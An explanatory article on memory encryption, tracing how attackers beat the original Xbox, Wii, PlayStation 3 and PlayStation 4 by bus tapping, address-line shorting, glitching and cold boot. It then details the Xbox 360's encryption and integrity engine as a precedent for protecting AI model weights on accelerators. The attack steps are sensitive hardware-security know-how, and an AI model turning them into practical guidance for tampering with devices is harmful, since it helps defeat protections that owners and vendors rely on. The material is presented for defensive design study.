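# Memory encryption in game consoles as a precedent for AI accelerators

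## What does memory encryption protect, and from whom?

Memory encryption means encrypting data as it leaves a processor for external memory and decrypting it on the way back, with a key that stays inside the processor. Someone who taps the wires between the two, or who removes the memory and reads it elsewhere, gets only encrypted data. *Memory Encryption* (Henson and Taylor, 2013) traces the first patents to 1979 and notes that early work mostly aimed to stop people from copying software. Makers of game consoles still use it for that purpose, while makers of server processors use it to let customers run programs on someone else's computer without the operator's software reading the program or its data.

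### Why data leaves the chip, and where an attacker can reach it

A die is a single piece of silicon. Gueron, who invented the memory encryption hardware that Intel built, calls on-die storage very expensive in *Intel® Software Guard Extensions (Intel® SGX) Memory Encryption Engine (MEE)* (2016). A processor therefore keeps only a small cache of recently used data on the die and the rest in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which manufacturers make as separate chips. Data travels between the two in fixed-size blocks called cache lines, which are 64 bytes long on Intel's processors and 128 on the Xbox 360, Microsoft's 2005 console.

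Data moving between the processor and memory is easiest to intercept on the circuit board, where copper lines called traces connect the chips. An attacker can also target the memory chips themselves. In a cold boot attack, someone chills the memory with refrigerant so that its contents fade slowly, then removes it and reads it in a different machine. Henson and Taylor say that some information persists for several minutes even without cooling. Sometimes the processor and memory share one package, the housing around the silicon, and the connections run inside it. An attacker then has to open the housing while keeping everything working.

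Attacking a chip's die is much harder than attacking the circuit board around it. In *SoK*, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) put the features that an attacker must manipulate on a board at a hundred to a million times the size of those on a chip. An attacker can work on the board with a soldering iron and an optical microscope, but needs microprobing stations and focused ion beams, which can cut and rewire silicon, to work on the die. Designers therefore usually trust the chip and assume that anything outside it may be compromised.

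One popular board-level tool is the interposer, a small circuit that the attacker inserts between processor and memory. In a notice about two such attacks on its processors, Intel distinguishes passive interposers, which read the traffic, from active ones, which make several memory addresses lead to the same physical location. Cost estimates have fallen sharply. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier figure of about $170,000 for an interposer set-up, but they built their own for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand logic analysers (instruments that record digital signals). KU Leuven reports that its researchers' active device cost less than 50 euros. Both teams attacked server memory, which plugs into a slot. Console makers solder the memory down, so inserting an interposer is harder there, but still feasible for someone skilled at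 soldering.

### Reading, altering and replaying

The simplest use of this access is to read the traffic. A system provides confidentiality if someone who sees the contents of memory learns nothing about the data. Integrity protection is a separate property that lets the processor detect whether someone has changed what it stored, usually using a check value that only the processor can compute.

A subtler attack is replay, in which the attacker copies a piece of memory along with its check value, waits until the processor has written something newer to the same place, and puts the old copy back. An ordinary check passes because the old copy is genuine. If a location held "allowed" a minute ago and holds "refused" now, the attacker can restore "allowed" without the key. A freshness guarantee rules this out by ensuring that a read returns whatever the processor last wrote to that address.

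*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes a worse case involving Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an Intel feature that runs code in isolated regions called enclaves. An attacker records the memory image of a forged enclave, waits for the genuine enclave to load, and overwrites it with the recording. The processor then runs the forged enclave but reports the identity of the genuine one.

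Encryption alone keeps memory confidential, but it does not reliably prevent tampering. Henson and Taylor thought that it would help, since an attacker without the key cannot write meaningful code into encrypted memory. Whatever they write decrypts to garbage, and the program probably crashes. But an attacker can sometimes exploit the errors that this garbage causes. *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* (2016) describes an attack on a software imitation of AMD's memory encryption, built because AMD's hardware was not yet available. The researchers induced faults while GnuPG, a widely used encryption program, was computing an RSA signature, and recovered the user's private key. This was a proof of concept, and the paper discusses the obstacles to doing it in practice. *Parma* (2023), a design for protected cloud software, calls AMD's encryption necessary but not sufficient,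 and lists both blind corruption and replay among the attacks that it leaves open. A claim that a machine "encrypts its memory" therefore leaves open how much of that memory it also checks, and on the Xbox 360 the two amounts were very different.

### One cache line, out and back

Gueron's engine for SGX is a good example because it provides all three properties and he published the details. At every reset, a hardware random-number generator on the die makes new keys, which never leave the die, so any ciphertext an attacker recorded before the reset is useless afterwards.

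Now suppose that the cache needs room and the processor sends a 64-byte line out to DRAM. The engine raises a counter, called the version, that belongs to that line's address. It splits the line into four 16-byte blocks, P0 to P3, and computes

```
C_i = P_i XOR AES_K(version, address, i)      for i = 0, 1, 2, 3
tag = MAC_K'(C, version, address)
```

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a cipher that works on 16 bytes at a time. Here it turns the version, address and block number into 16 bytes that look random to anyone without the key K, and XOR combines those bytes with the data bit by bit. The message authentication code (MAC) is a check value, or tag, that the engine computes with a separate key, K', and cuts to 56 bits. The engine writes the ciphertext, tag and version to DRAM.

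When the processor reads the data back, the engine fetches all three, recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. If the tags match, the engine XORs the ciphertext with the same AES output to recover the data. If they differ, it discards the data before it reaches the cache and locks the memory controller. The machine then hangs until somebody reboots it, which generates new keys, so an attacker gets only one wrong guess per boot. Gueron estimates that a successful forgery would take about two million years even at a thousand guesses a second, which is faster than the processor can reset.

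But the version counter now sits in DRAM, where an attacker can roll it back along with the rest. Intel prevents this with a tree, in which further tags and counters protect the versions, and each level is protected by the next, up to a small set of counters that stays on the die. Three kilobytes on the die can protect 96 MB of data this way. The scheme needs about 26 MB of extra DRAM for tags and counters, and a single write takes around five cache lines of traffic when the engine's small cache does not help. Gueron measured a slowdown between 2.2% and 12% on one benchmark program, 5.5% on average. Encryption that uses only the address needs none of that extra memory or traffic, which gives a designer under pressure a reason to keep the cipher and drop the tree.

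Even with the full scheme, an observer can still see when the processor writes and to which address; Gueron states explicitly that hiding this was not a goal. Memory encryption also doesn't stop an attacker from glitching the processor, which means briefly disturbing its supply voltage, clock or reset line so that it skips or corrupts an instruction. Harrison and colleagues classify this as a board-level attack because the chip itself stays intact.

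### When the same data gives the same ciphertext

Cheaper designs leave out the version counter. *Cipherfix* (2022) describes the one in AMD's server processors. The memory controller derives a value t, the tweak, from the address and a random seed chosen at boot, and computes C = AES_K(P XOR t) XOR t. Equal data at two different addresses gives different ciphertext, which is what the tweak is for. At any one address, however, t stays the same until the next reboot, and this makes the encryption deterministic. With invented values, an observer on the bus might record:

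```
10:00   write to address 4000   data 0000   ciphertext 9F3A
10:05   write to address 4000   data 0000   ciphertext 9F3A
```

The observer sees only the addresses and the ciphertext, and cannot decrypt 9F3A. But the observer can tell from the repeated ciphertext that the same value came back, and a different ciphertext at 10:05 would have shown that the value had changed. Adding a version counter to the formula would make the two ciphertexts unrelated, whatever the data.

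This leak is enough to steal keys. *Cipherfix* recounts how earlier researchers extracted cryptographic keys from AMD's protected virtual machines by matching changes in ciphertext against the known steps of the program. Chuang and colleagues did something similar by tapping the memory bus of a current Intel server. The signing routine they attacked looks up entries in a table, selecting each one using a few bits of a secret number that is used for only one signature. They built a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts, matched each lookup against it, and recovered the number piece by piece. Anyone who has that number and the finished signature can calculate the private key.

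Intel's earlier, counter-based SGX engine would have resisted this. Chuang and colleagues link its replacement to a wish to protect up to a terabyte of memory, compared with the old design's limit of 512 MB. Sakurai (2026) adds in *TEE Anchor* that performance was part of the reason Intel discontinued the older version, and that a repair requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor. Intel therefore gave up the best-documented engine with all three properties for a weaker one, at least partly because of size and speed.

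### The owner as adversary

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation for the bus attack on its server chips, because physical attacks are out of scope for the product. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the design treats the cloud company's software as untrusted but assumes that the company, which controls the building, will not tamper with the hardware. That assumption is defensible for a guarded data centre.

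A console has to be protected from its owner, who may want pirated games or an advantage in online play and has unlimited private access to the machine. On a PC, the owner wants the security to work, and the adversary is a thief or malicious software. Console manufacturers have a commercial reason to worry about owners, because they sell the console below cost and earn the money back on games, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1*, an attendee's notes on a talk by Tony Chen of Microsoft. Chen's team therefore assumed that attackers would get at every exposed pin. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) also treats all data that the Xbox One reads from flash storage, the hard drive and even DRAM as untrusted.

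Hobbyists of this kind have more resources than the word suggests, mainly time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that the console's boot ROM, the first code the chip runs, went unbroken for roughly twelve years before a researcher defeated it, and hobbyists had no deadline to meet. Consoles are also cheap enough that a hobbyist can buy several and ruin a few. Field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic the buyer can reconfigure, let one person record the traffic on a fast bus or fire a pulse at an exact moment, which once required custom silicon. And a method that took one expert years to develop can end up as a cheap add-on chip that other owners solder in.

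People who attack consoles seldom have a semiconductor laboratory. Microsoft's designers assumed that nobody would spend thousands of dollars on chipmakers' analysis tools to save the price of some games. That assumption is about typical attackers, and there are exceptions. In 3mdeb's notes, Chen also describes a group that bought several consoles and tried to strip the processor layer by layer.

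### GDDR, HBM and bandwidth

Bandwidth is the amount of data that can pass between processor and memory each second. Graphics needs a lot of it, so recent consoles use GDDR, a fast type of DRAM in separate chips on the board around the processor. The GDDR7 standard, published in 2024 by the industry body JEDEC, allows up to 192 gigabytes per second per chip. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) achieves higher bandwidth by using many more connections. The manufacturer stacks memory dies and places the stack beside the processor, inside the same package. Under JEDEC's 2025 HBM4 standard, a stack holds 4 to 16 memory dies and has an interface 2,048 bits wide, which carries up to 2 terabytes per second, more than ten GDDR7 chips combined. The silicon slab that usually carries those connections is also called an interposer, but it is unrelated to the attacker's device.

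Memory encryption passes every byte through a cipher, so higher bandwidth requires more encryption hardware on the die or slows the machine. However, data in HBM is harder to intercept because it no longer crosses the circuit board, where soldering irons and logic analysers are most useful. Gueron drew the security boundary for SGX around the processor package. When DRAM is on the board, drawing the boundary around the die instead makes little difference. With HBM the choice matters, because data in the stack has left the die but is still inside the package.

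AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, commonly store a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The company that houses an accelerator has physical access to it, much as a player has to a console. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights in recent Nvidia chips as plaintext behind access controls, though accounts of the newest generation differ.

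## What happened to consoles that left their buses and memory unencrypted?

Microsoft had little time to develop its first console, the 2001 Xbox, and built it largely from PC parts. The Intel processor, 64 MB of main memory and two support chips exchanged data over groups of wires called buses, which Microsoft left unencrypted. To keep owners from running copied games or their own software, Microsoft relied on a chain of trust, in which each piece of software checks the next before starting it. The chain began with a 512-byte program, the secret boot block, which contained the key for decrypting the next program. Anyone who obtained that key could replace all the software that followed.

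### The original Xbox: a key on a fast bus

The best place for the boot block was the processor die, where the code would never have crossed an exposed wire. But Microsoft wanted cheap, off-the-shelf processors, which ruled this out, as Steil (2005) explains in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*. Microsoft instead put the block in the southbridge, a support chip that handles the drives and controllers. At every start, the processor fetched the unencrypted code and key through a second support chip, the northbridge, which was connected to the southbridge by a fast link called HyperTransport. According to Steil, a former Microsoft employee confirmed that the developers thought nobody could tap this link.

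The Xbox's designers had at least considered that someone might listen in on main memory. Huang (2002) notes in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* that the boot block never writes its key there. Huang was a doctoral student at MIT when he took his Xbox apart and read out its flash chip, which holds the encrypted operating system. He found what looked like the boot code at the top of the chip, but its decryption routine produced only noise. The console still booted after he overwrote the location where the processor should have started, so the real code had to be somewhere else. Huang thought the false code was a clever decoy, but Steil later wrote that Microsoft's build tools had included an old version of the boot block by accident.

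Huang then considered five ways of getting at the real one:

| Route | Signals to tap | Clock | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the southbridge | none | – | Needs a facility to strip the chip layer by layer, and an electron microscope |
| Step through the boot sequence using the processor's test port | none | – | Needs a socket costing hundreds to thousands of dollars, and largely proprietary codes |
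| Main memory bus | 128 data pins | 200 MHz, two transfers per cycle | Four adapters at about $600 each, and the key might never appear |
| Processor to northbridge | at least 64 data pins | 133 MHz | Hard to tap so many lines without disturbing the signals |
| Northbridge to southbridge (HyperTransport) | 10 | 200 MHz, two transfers per cycle | Speed, and a type of signalling that few logic analysers support |

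Andrew Huang chose to tap the original Xbox's HyperTransport bus. Its traces ran in straight lines across the circuit board, and Microsoft had printed labels beside the clock and strobe signals. A commercial HyperTransport analyser cost $25,000 or more, not including the high-end logic analyser it required.

Huang built his own tap, a small circuit board whose edge had copper lines in the same pattern as the Xbox's traces. He shaped that edge with a belt sander, sanded the protective coating off the traces, fixed the board in place with epoxy, and soldered the two sets of lines together under a microscope. A converter chip on the board passed the signals to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which recorded them. He tapped only the lines that carried data towards the processor.

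The tap board cost $33. Huang used an FPGA board he had from his thesis work, but he recommended a newer chip costing about $50. In the slides of a talk also titled *Keeping Secrets In Hardware* (2002), he estimated that a purpose-built tap board with its own FPGA would cost $50 to $100. The project took three weeks of his spare time, including five days for a manufacturer to make the board. These prices don't account for his skill, since he had to arrange the FPGA's input circuits by hand before they could keep up with the bus. Steil also points out that Huang could use MIT's hardware laboratory.

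The recording contained data without addresses, so Huang had to work out which blocks were secret code and what order they went in. He took a captured block to be secret code if its first word did not appear anywhere in the flash chip, and he used the decoy as a template for the order. To find the key, he tried decrypting with each run of 16 consecutive bytes in the recording and checked the distribution of the decrypted bytes to see which run worked.

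### What the key was worth

Every Xbox had the same key, so Huang had to extract it only once. Microsoft encrypted the next program but did not effectively protect its integrity. It used RC4, a cipher that generates a stream of random-looking bytes from the key and combines it with the data, and the boot block checked only that the last four bytes decrypted to a fixed value. This check would have worked with a cipher in which one altered byte garbles everything after it. But RC4 decrypts each byte independently, as Steil explains, so an attacker could change almost all of the program and still pass the check by leaving the last four bytes alone.

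Xbox owners soon began soldering modchips, small add-on boards, into their consoles. The early ones needed 31 wires because they were connected in parallel with the flash chip. Hackers then noticed that an Xbox with no working flash chip tries to load its software over a slower serial bus, which Microsoft used in the factory. Modchip makers used this bus to reduce the number of wires to nine.

Attackers could also get in without tapping the bus. Before decrypting anything, the boot block ran a list of hardware set-up commands that Microsoft stored in the flash chip with no encryption or integrity check. A hacker known as visor told Huang that an altered list could make the processor run other code before reaching the decryption step. An attacker could therefore have bypassed the system without the key, though the recovered boot code made the system's weaknesses much easier to study.

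Huang concluded that a bus's high performance alone does not protect it, because cheap FPGAs and quick circuit-board manufacturing allow "even poor students" to tap one. Encrypting the HyperTransport link would have hidden the key, but the processor, an off-the-shelf part, lacked the decryption hardware and the key of its own that this required. Huang also thought the penalties in power, reliability and speed would be too high. He suggested trusting no bus and having the boot block verify a digital signature. The console would then hold only a public key, which an attacker who tapped the bus could not use to sign software.

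An attacker could alter what the processor receives. Huang describes an override attack, in which precisely timed pulses on the HyperTransport link replace the processor's first jump instruction with one that leads to the attacker's code. If the link were encrypted, the attacker could not choose the resulting instruction, and if the data also carried a check value, the processor could reject it. An attacker could also patch the program in main memory after it passed the signature check. Huang mentions a rumour that an attack on Sony's PlayStation 2 changed the contents of its fast Rambus memory in this way while the console ran, but he gives no evidence for it.

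### The Wii: tweezers on an address line

After the Xbox, console makers moved the hidden boot code onto a processor die. In the talk *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail*, console hackers Bushing, Sven and colleagues (2010) compare the original Xbox, Nintendo's Wii, Sony's PlayStation 3 and the Xbox 360, and name the Xbox 360 as the only one that encrypts its memory.

Nintendo released the Wii in 2006 with a 64 MB chip of GDDR3 graphics memory. A small security processor kept its software and cryptographic keys in the top 12 MB, and the hardware blocked the main processor from reading that area. The Wii could also run games for its predecessor, the GameCube, which were unsigned, so hackers could run their own programs in GameCube mode. Those programs could access only the bottom 16 MB of the chip, but the console did not clear the other 48 MB when it switched modes. In *Console Hacking 2008*,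 marcan and bushing (2008) describe how their group, Team Twiizers, gained access to that memory.

A processor selects a location in a memory chip by setting voltages on the chip's address lines. Forcing one of those lines to the wrong voltage makes a request for a permitted address reach a forbidden one. WiiBrew's *Tweezer Attack* describes how a team did this to the Wii by bridging connections on the memory chip with a pair of tweezers. The team's program could read only a 16 MB window of memory, so they moved the window until they had copied all 64 MB. The program sent the data to a computer bit by bit through a controller port. Intel's notice about active interposers, nearly two decades later, concerned the same basic trick of redirecting memory requests to the wrong address.

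The copy contained all the keys in plaintext, including a common key that every Wii shared. With that key, the team could decrypt any Wii game and the security processor's software. The team found that this software mistakenly compared digital signatures as text, so the comparison stopped at the first zero byte. A forged signature made entirely of zeros therefore passed whenever the program's fingerprint also began with a zero byte, which an attacker could arrange by changing a few bytes of the program and trying again. Bushing and colleagues estimated that Nintendo made about 30 million consoles before it fixed the mistake.

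marcan.st (2008) carries slides from a Spanish event that July, by which time Nintendo had moved the keys to memory on the chip. The move came too late, because the common key was already out.

Encryption would have stopped the tweezer attack only if it depended on the memory address. The attackers read the memory through the console's own hardware, so an engine that used one key in the same way everywhere would have decrypted the contents for them. With an address-dependent tweak like AMD's, the engine would have applied the tweak for the permitted address to data from the forbidden one and produced garbage. A check value that covers the address, as in Gueron's design, would have detected the change of address. Clearing the memory before entering GameCube mode would have been a much simpler remedy.

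### The PlayStation 3: a write that never arrived

Sony at first let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux, but ran it under a hypervisor, the console's most privileged software, which controls what other software may do. When Sony removed the Linux option from a new model in September 2009, George Hotz, already known for breaking into the iPhone, started work on the console. He told The Register that the attack took five weeks (*Once impenetrable PS3 cracked wide open*, 2010).

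His target was the page table, a list in main memory of the areas that a program may read and write. Only the hypervisor may edit it. Hackaday's *ps3 exploit released* (2010) and Bushing and colleagues describe the steps:

1. A program running under Linux asks for a block of memory, and the hypervisor adds many page-table entries that point to it.
2. The program gives the block back, and the hypervisor starts deleting those entries.
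3. During the deletions, Hotz presses a button on an FPGA board, which holds the memory bus low for 40 nanoseconds. If the timing is lucky, one deletion has no effect, and Linux can still write to a block that the hypervisor has marked as free.
4. The program requests a new address space, for which the hypervisor needs a new page table. With more luck, it puts the table in that same block.
5. The program edits the table to give itself access to the hypervisor's own memory.

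In instructions that Darknet (2010) quotes, Hotz tells the user to expect crashes and keep trying. When the attack worked, he had read and write access to all of the system's memory. LinuxSecurity's *PS3 Hack by GeoHot* quotes him as saying he had copied the hypervisor's code.

Bushing and colleagues call this "kind of an academic hack", because the hardware was awkward, the method was unreliable, and nobody knew what to do with the copied code. Most of the damage to Sony's security in 2010 had other causes. Encrypting main memory would not have fixed the software bug that a USB device exploited to run copied games, or Sony's reuse of a supposedly random number in its signatures, which let Bushing's group calculate private signing keys.

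Sony could fix software but could not change the memory bus in consoles it had already sold. An analysis in Threatpost's *Inside the PlayStation 3 Exploit* predicted that someone could package the glitch into a modchip with a microcontroller and a little extra circuitry, because the timing did not have to be very precise. That took a long time. PS3 Developer wiki's *Vulnerabilities* credits a hacker with reimplementing the attack in 2025 on the last PlayStation 3 model and recent system software. In January 2026, Notebookcheck's *An 'updated' PS3 hardware mod unlocks CELL and RSX overclocking* described a modification that uses a Raspberry Pi Pico, a hobbyist microcontroller board, to interfere with the console's main memory and run modified system software.

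Encryption alone would probably not have stopped Hotz's original glitch. If the write that deletes a page-table entry never reaches memory, the old entry remains there, correctly encrypted, and an ordinary check value stored beside it still matches. The result is the same as a replay, although the attacker has not recorded or restored any data. Detecting the stale entry requires a freshness guarantee, for instance from a counter or check value on the die, where a pulse on the memory bus cannot block the update. Bushing and colleagues said that the Xbox 360 prevents both taps and glitches in the protected areas of its memory. They credited encryption and a second feature, which appears in the court transcript of the talk as "memory caching" but was almost certainly hashing, a form of integrity check.

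### The PlayStation 4: memory that outlasted a power cut

A later attack on Sony's PlayStation 4 copied the memory of its southbridge without access to a bus. The southbridge is a small computer with its own DDR3 memory, which the console's main processor can address directly. *Mess with the best die like the rest (mode)* (2018), a set of slides from the REcon security conference, describes a cold boot attack without the cooling, in which attackers cut the power so briefly that the memory keeps its contents, and then read them out. The copy included page tables and other structures from the southbridge's operating system, which Sony stores on the hard drive only in encrypted and signed form.

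Memory encryption with a new key at every reset, as in Gueron's engine, would have made the leftover data unreadable. Integrity protection would have mattered less, because the attacker only wanted to read the data.

### Width and speed

Speed did little to protect the original Xbox. Huang tapped the HyperTransport link and avoided the main memory bus, which had the same clock speed, and the processor bus, which had a slower one. Microsoft's developers worried about how fast each wire switched, but Huang's main concern was how many wires he would have to solder, and the link was much narrower than either bus. Its eight data lines could carry about 400 megabytes per second, a sixteenth of what main memory could.

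A wide bus mainly hinders attackers who want to record all of its traffic, though. Team Twiizers needed to interfere with only a few connections at a time, and Hotz needed one well-timed pulse. Neither had to keep up with the data, because the console's own processor read it for them. Even recording a wide bus has become affordable, as Chuang and colleagues' server tap showed. Designers might assume that high-bandwidth memory, whose interface is far wider, is too difficult to tap, much as Microsoft assumed about HyperTransport, although an attacker would also have to open the memory's package.

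## How did the Xbox 360 encrypt and check its memory?

For the Xbox 360, Microsoft switched from off-the-shelf processors to a custom one designed by IBM, with security hardware that Microsoft added to the die. The chip has 32 KB of boot ROM, 768 one-time fuses that hold data including keys unique to each console, and 64 KB of static memory (SRAM), which is fast but takes up a lot of die space. A block called the security engine encrypts and checks data on its way to main memory. The processor and graphics chip share 512 MB of main memory, which is on the circuit board rather than on the die.

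Most public knowledge of the security engine comes from hackers and patents. *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 1* (icode4.coffee, 2025) gives the fullest account. Its author, Ryan Miceli, found a new way past the console's hypervisor. He had to work from outside the chip because the engine's location on the die is still unknown, and tracing its circuits would take an electron microscope and a lot of money. Microsoft filed several patents on the idea in August 2004. IBM filed a related application that November and a continuation in 2014, which became the patent *Secure memory control parameters in table look aside buffer data fields* (Hall, 2015). Miceli lists IBM's patent among Microsoft's and warns that the patents do not match the console exactly, but they are still the best guide to the steps he could not observe.

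### Four routes to the same memory

It takes 29 bits of address to reach any byte of 512 MB. The Xbox 360's processor works with 64-bit addresses and can use at least 52 of those bits to specify a location, so it had plenty to spare. Microsoft used two of them to choose how an access reaches memory. Miceli calls the four options pathways:

| Route | Treatment | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Ordinary data |
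| 1 | Encryption and an integrity check | The hypervisor and its data: page tables, key storage, add-on hypervisor code |
| 2 | None; leads to parts of the processor chip | Boot ROM, SRAM, fuses, the security engine's controls |
| 3 | Encryption only | The code of the operating system and games, and a few lists that they share with the hypervisor |

Only the hypervisor can use route 2. Routes 0, 1 and 3 all lead to the same memory chips, so every location in main memory has several addresses, and the address used determines what the security engine does. If the hypervisor writes a line through route 1, a program that reads it through route 0 gets ciphertext. If an attacker writes plain data to a location that the hypervisor then reads through route 1, the engine decrypts it to garbage and the check fails. *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007) described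 the same arrangement 18 years before Miceli.

Microsoft made route 1 the hypervisor's default. The hardware adds a base value, held in a processor register, to each address the hypervisor uses, and the hypervisor sets that value so that the sum selects route 1. To use another route, the hypervisor has to set the topmost bit of the address, which tells the hardware to skip the addition. The hypervisor should therefore never read unchecked memory by accident, although a bug in two 2006 versions let attackers set that bit.

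Using the address to choose the treatment also saves time. The processor already looks up each program's memory in a page table before accessing it, and the page-table entry can hold the route along with the location. Morais (2010), in *System and method for applying security to memory reads and writes*, points out that the processor then needs no second table to record which memory to protect. In this patent, the 12 highest bits of a 42-bit address never leave the chip, so someone tapping the address lines cannot tell whether the engine checked a given line of memory. The console's two route bits and 10-bit whitening value, described below, also total 12 bits.

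### How a line becomes ciphertext

When the hypervisor changes a page table entry, the 128-byte cache line that contains it eventually has to go back to memory. According to Miceli, the engine encrypts the line using a secret key, some part of the line's address and the whitening value. At every start, the engine makes new keys with a random-number generator on the die, one for route 1 and another for route 3. An attacker who records the encrypted line therefore can't use it after a restart, at another address, through the other route, or with a different whitening value.

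The accounts of the hackers stop there, but Morais's patent shows how such a scheme could combine these ingredients. It splits the line into eight blocks of 16 bytes, P0 to P7, and gives each block a key of its own, K0 to K7. It then changes all eight keys according to the address:

```
A   = the address, without its 7 lowest bits         (35 bits)
D   = Toeplitz(KG, A)                                (128 bits)
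C_i = AES with key (K_i XOR D), applied to P_i       for i = 0 to 7
```

The seven lowest bits only pick a byte within the line, so the remaining 35 identify the line, its route and its whitening value. KG is another secret key. A Toeplitz function scrambles bits with a secret key. It starts with a result of all zeros and goes through the input one bit at a time. Wherever the input bit is 1, it XORs a stretch of the key into the result. For each successive input bit, the stretch starts one place further along the key. Hardware can process all the input bits at once with layers of XOR gates, so the function adds little delay.

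The patents stress delay because the processor may have to wait for the engine whenever it needs data that isn't in its cache. Morais draws eight AES circuits that encrypt the whole line in parallel, and mentions as an alternative a single circuit that handles the blocks one at a time. Microsoft's *System and method for using address bits to affect encryption*, on which IBM's Hall is also an inventor, uses a single circuit and feeds the block's number, 0 to 7, into the Toeplitz function. A single circuit takes up less of the die but takes longer to finish the line. It isn't publicly known which version Microsoft built.

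The cipher mode is uncertain too. Miceli writes that the console uses "what I believe to be AES ECB". Electronic codebook mode (ECB) encrypts each 16-byte block separately with the same key, so equal blocks produce equal ciphertext. If the console used one key for a whole line, an observer could spot repeated blocks within that line. The separate keys in Morais's patent would prevent this. *Reset Hack Glitch* (2012), a forum copy of a write-up about a later attack, also identifies the cipher as AES, with a 128-bit key.

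Both versions would have stopped the attack that defeated the original Xbox, whose RC4 cipher let attackers change one byte of a program without disturbing the rest. With AES, changing any part of an encrypted 16-byte block makes the whole block decrypt to unpredictable bytes. An attacker can still damage one block and leave the line's other seven intact, but can't choose what the damaged block decrypts to.

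### The whitening value

A console loads many programs into the same memory between restarts. If the encryption depended only on the key and the address, an attacker could save one program's ciphertext, wait for the console to load another program in its place, and put the old ciphertext back, where it would decrypt correctly.

The hypervisor therefore assigns a 10-bit whitening value to each 64 KB page of executable memory. It keeps a table of the values used for each page and goes through all 1,024 in order, using the next one each time it allocates the page. After that it picks values at random, so each later allocation has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reusing the value that was in effect when an attacker recorded the page. The other two sources of variety, a new key and a new address, still apply.

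The whitening value stays the same while a page is in use, so writing the same data to the same address twice in that time gives the same ciphertext. Researchers used this weakness to extract keys from AMD's and Intel's servers. It did less harm on route 3 because the hypervisor never lets a page be writable and executable at once. Programs therefore cannot change their own code while it runs, and an observer watching for repeated writes sees little. The weakness would have done much more harm with data, such as the changing values in a cryptographic calculation.

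Hall's patent for IBM uses whitening differently. It combines a whitening value with the data, as AMD's tweak does, and derives that value partly from a version number that can change with every write to memory. Old ciphertext then becomes useless as soon as the processor writes newer data. This resembles Gueron's later engine for SGX. The processor must track the version numbers, whereas the console's scheme needs only one whitening value per page, which fits in the page-table entry.

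### A check value that never leaves the chip

On route 1, the engine also computes a 16-bit check value for each line and stores it in the on-die SRAM. When the hypervisor reads the line back, the engine decrypts it, recomputes the check value and compares the two values. If they differ, the processor permanently halts the hardware thread that requested the data. The processor has six hardware threads, two on each of its three cores.

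Because the check value stays on the die, an attacker on the circuit board can't restore an old one. If the attacker records a line of the page table, waits for the hypervisor to update it, and puts the old ciphertext back, the engine decrypts it to the old contents and computes the old check value, which doesn't match the new one in the SRAM. This gives the hypervisor a freshness guarantee without the tree of counters that Intel needed for SGX.

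Hotz's PlayStation 3 glitch, which left a stale page-table entry in memory, would have failed on the Xbox 360 for the same reason. Page tables there were on route 1, so the engine would have updated the check value inside the chip even if the write never reached memory. The next read of the old entry would then have failed the check.

*System and method for using address bits to form an index* (Morais and Andrews, 2008) describes how the engine can find a check value without searching. A 64 KB page has 512 lines, so nine bits of the address give a line's position within the page. Six of the bits that never leave the chip select one of 64 groups of check values, which Miceli calls slots. For a line at position 63 in a page that uses slot 5, the engine goes to entry 5 × 512 + 63 = 2,623. Miceli found the same layout in the console, with 64 slots of 512 two-byte check values each. In his account,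 the slot number comes from the upper part of the whitening value.

These numbers set a firm limit on how much memory the console could check:

```
SRAM needed:      64 slots x 512 check values x 2 bytes   =  64 KB
Memory covered:   64 slots x 512 lines x 128 bytes        =   4 MB
```

That is less than 1% of the console's 512 MB. Main memory has 4,194,304 lines, so checking all of it the same way would have taken 8 MB of SRAM, 128 times what the chip had. The second-level cache shared by all three cores was only 1 MB.

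The check values could instead be stored off the die. In Hall's patent, the processor can encrypt them, store them in external memory, and keep recently used ones in a small cache. Gueron's engine later kept its check values in DRAM too, which saved on-die memory but used extra DRAM and added bus traffic. Microsoft's table covered far less memory but required no extra DRAM or bus traffic.

### How the hypervisor shared out 4 MB

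The hypervisor is small enough to work within this limit. Its code and data take up 256 KB, which Microsoft divided into four 64 KB segments with different whitening values. If a bug makes the hypervisor read past the end of one segment, the address still carries the first segment's whitening value, so the data decrypts wrongly and the thread halts. Page tables, key storage and the hypervisor's add-on code have their own slots. A program that overruns one of these areas can't alter the next without causing a check failure.

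The hypervisor can use any slot for any 64 KB page of main memory. It uses this flexibility when the operating system, which it does not trust, gives it a game to load. The file arrives in ordinary memory, where the operating system or a device on the board could change it. Before processing the data, the hypervisor switches it to route 1, encrypting it at the same physical location and filling a slot with check values. This prevents anyone from swapping in something else during processing. Loading programs, installing updates and handling keys each use separate slots, and a lock ensures that only one thread uses a slot at a time.

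Once the hypervisor has verified the game's digital signature, the code runs from route 3, which has no check values. This leaves the code open to an attack Huang suggested in 2002, patching a program in memory after it passes the signature check. Encryption made such a patch difficult on the Xbox 360 because the attacker could not control what the altered ciphertext would decrypt to. Anonymous Hacker adds that the keys made the patch hard to distribute, since a change that worked on one console would fail on every other one and even on the same console after a restart. But the processor would still execute the decrypted result. icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* describes how Miceli aimed his attack at this encrypted but unchecked memory.

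### How strong is a 16-bit check?

There are 65,536 possible 16-bit check values, so a random forgery passes once in 65,536 tries on average. If every failed attempt required a one-minute restart, an attacker would need about 45 days to succeed. Forging one of the 56-bit tags in Intel's SGX would take roughly a trillion times as long at the same rate.

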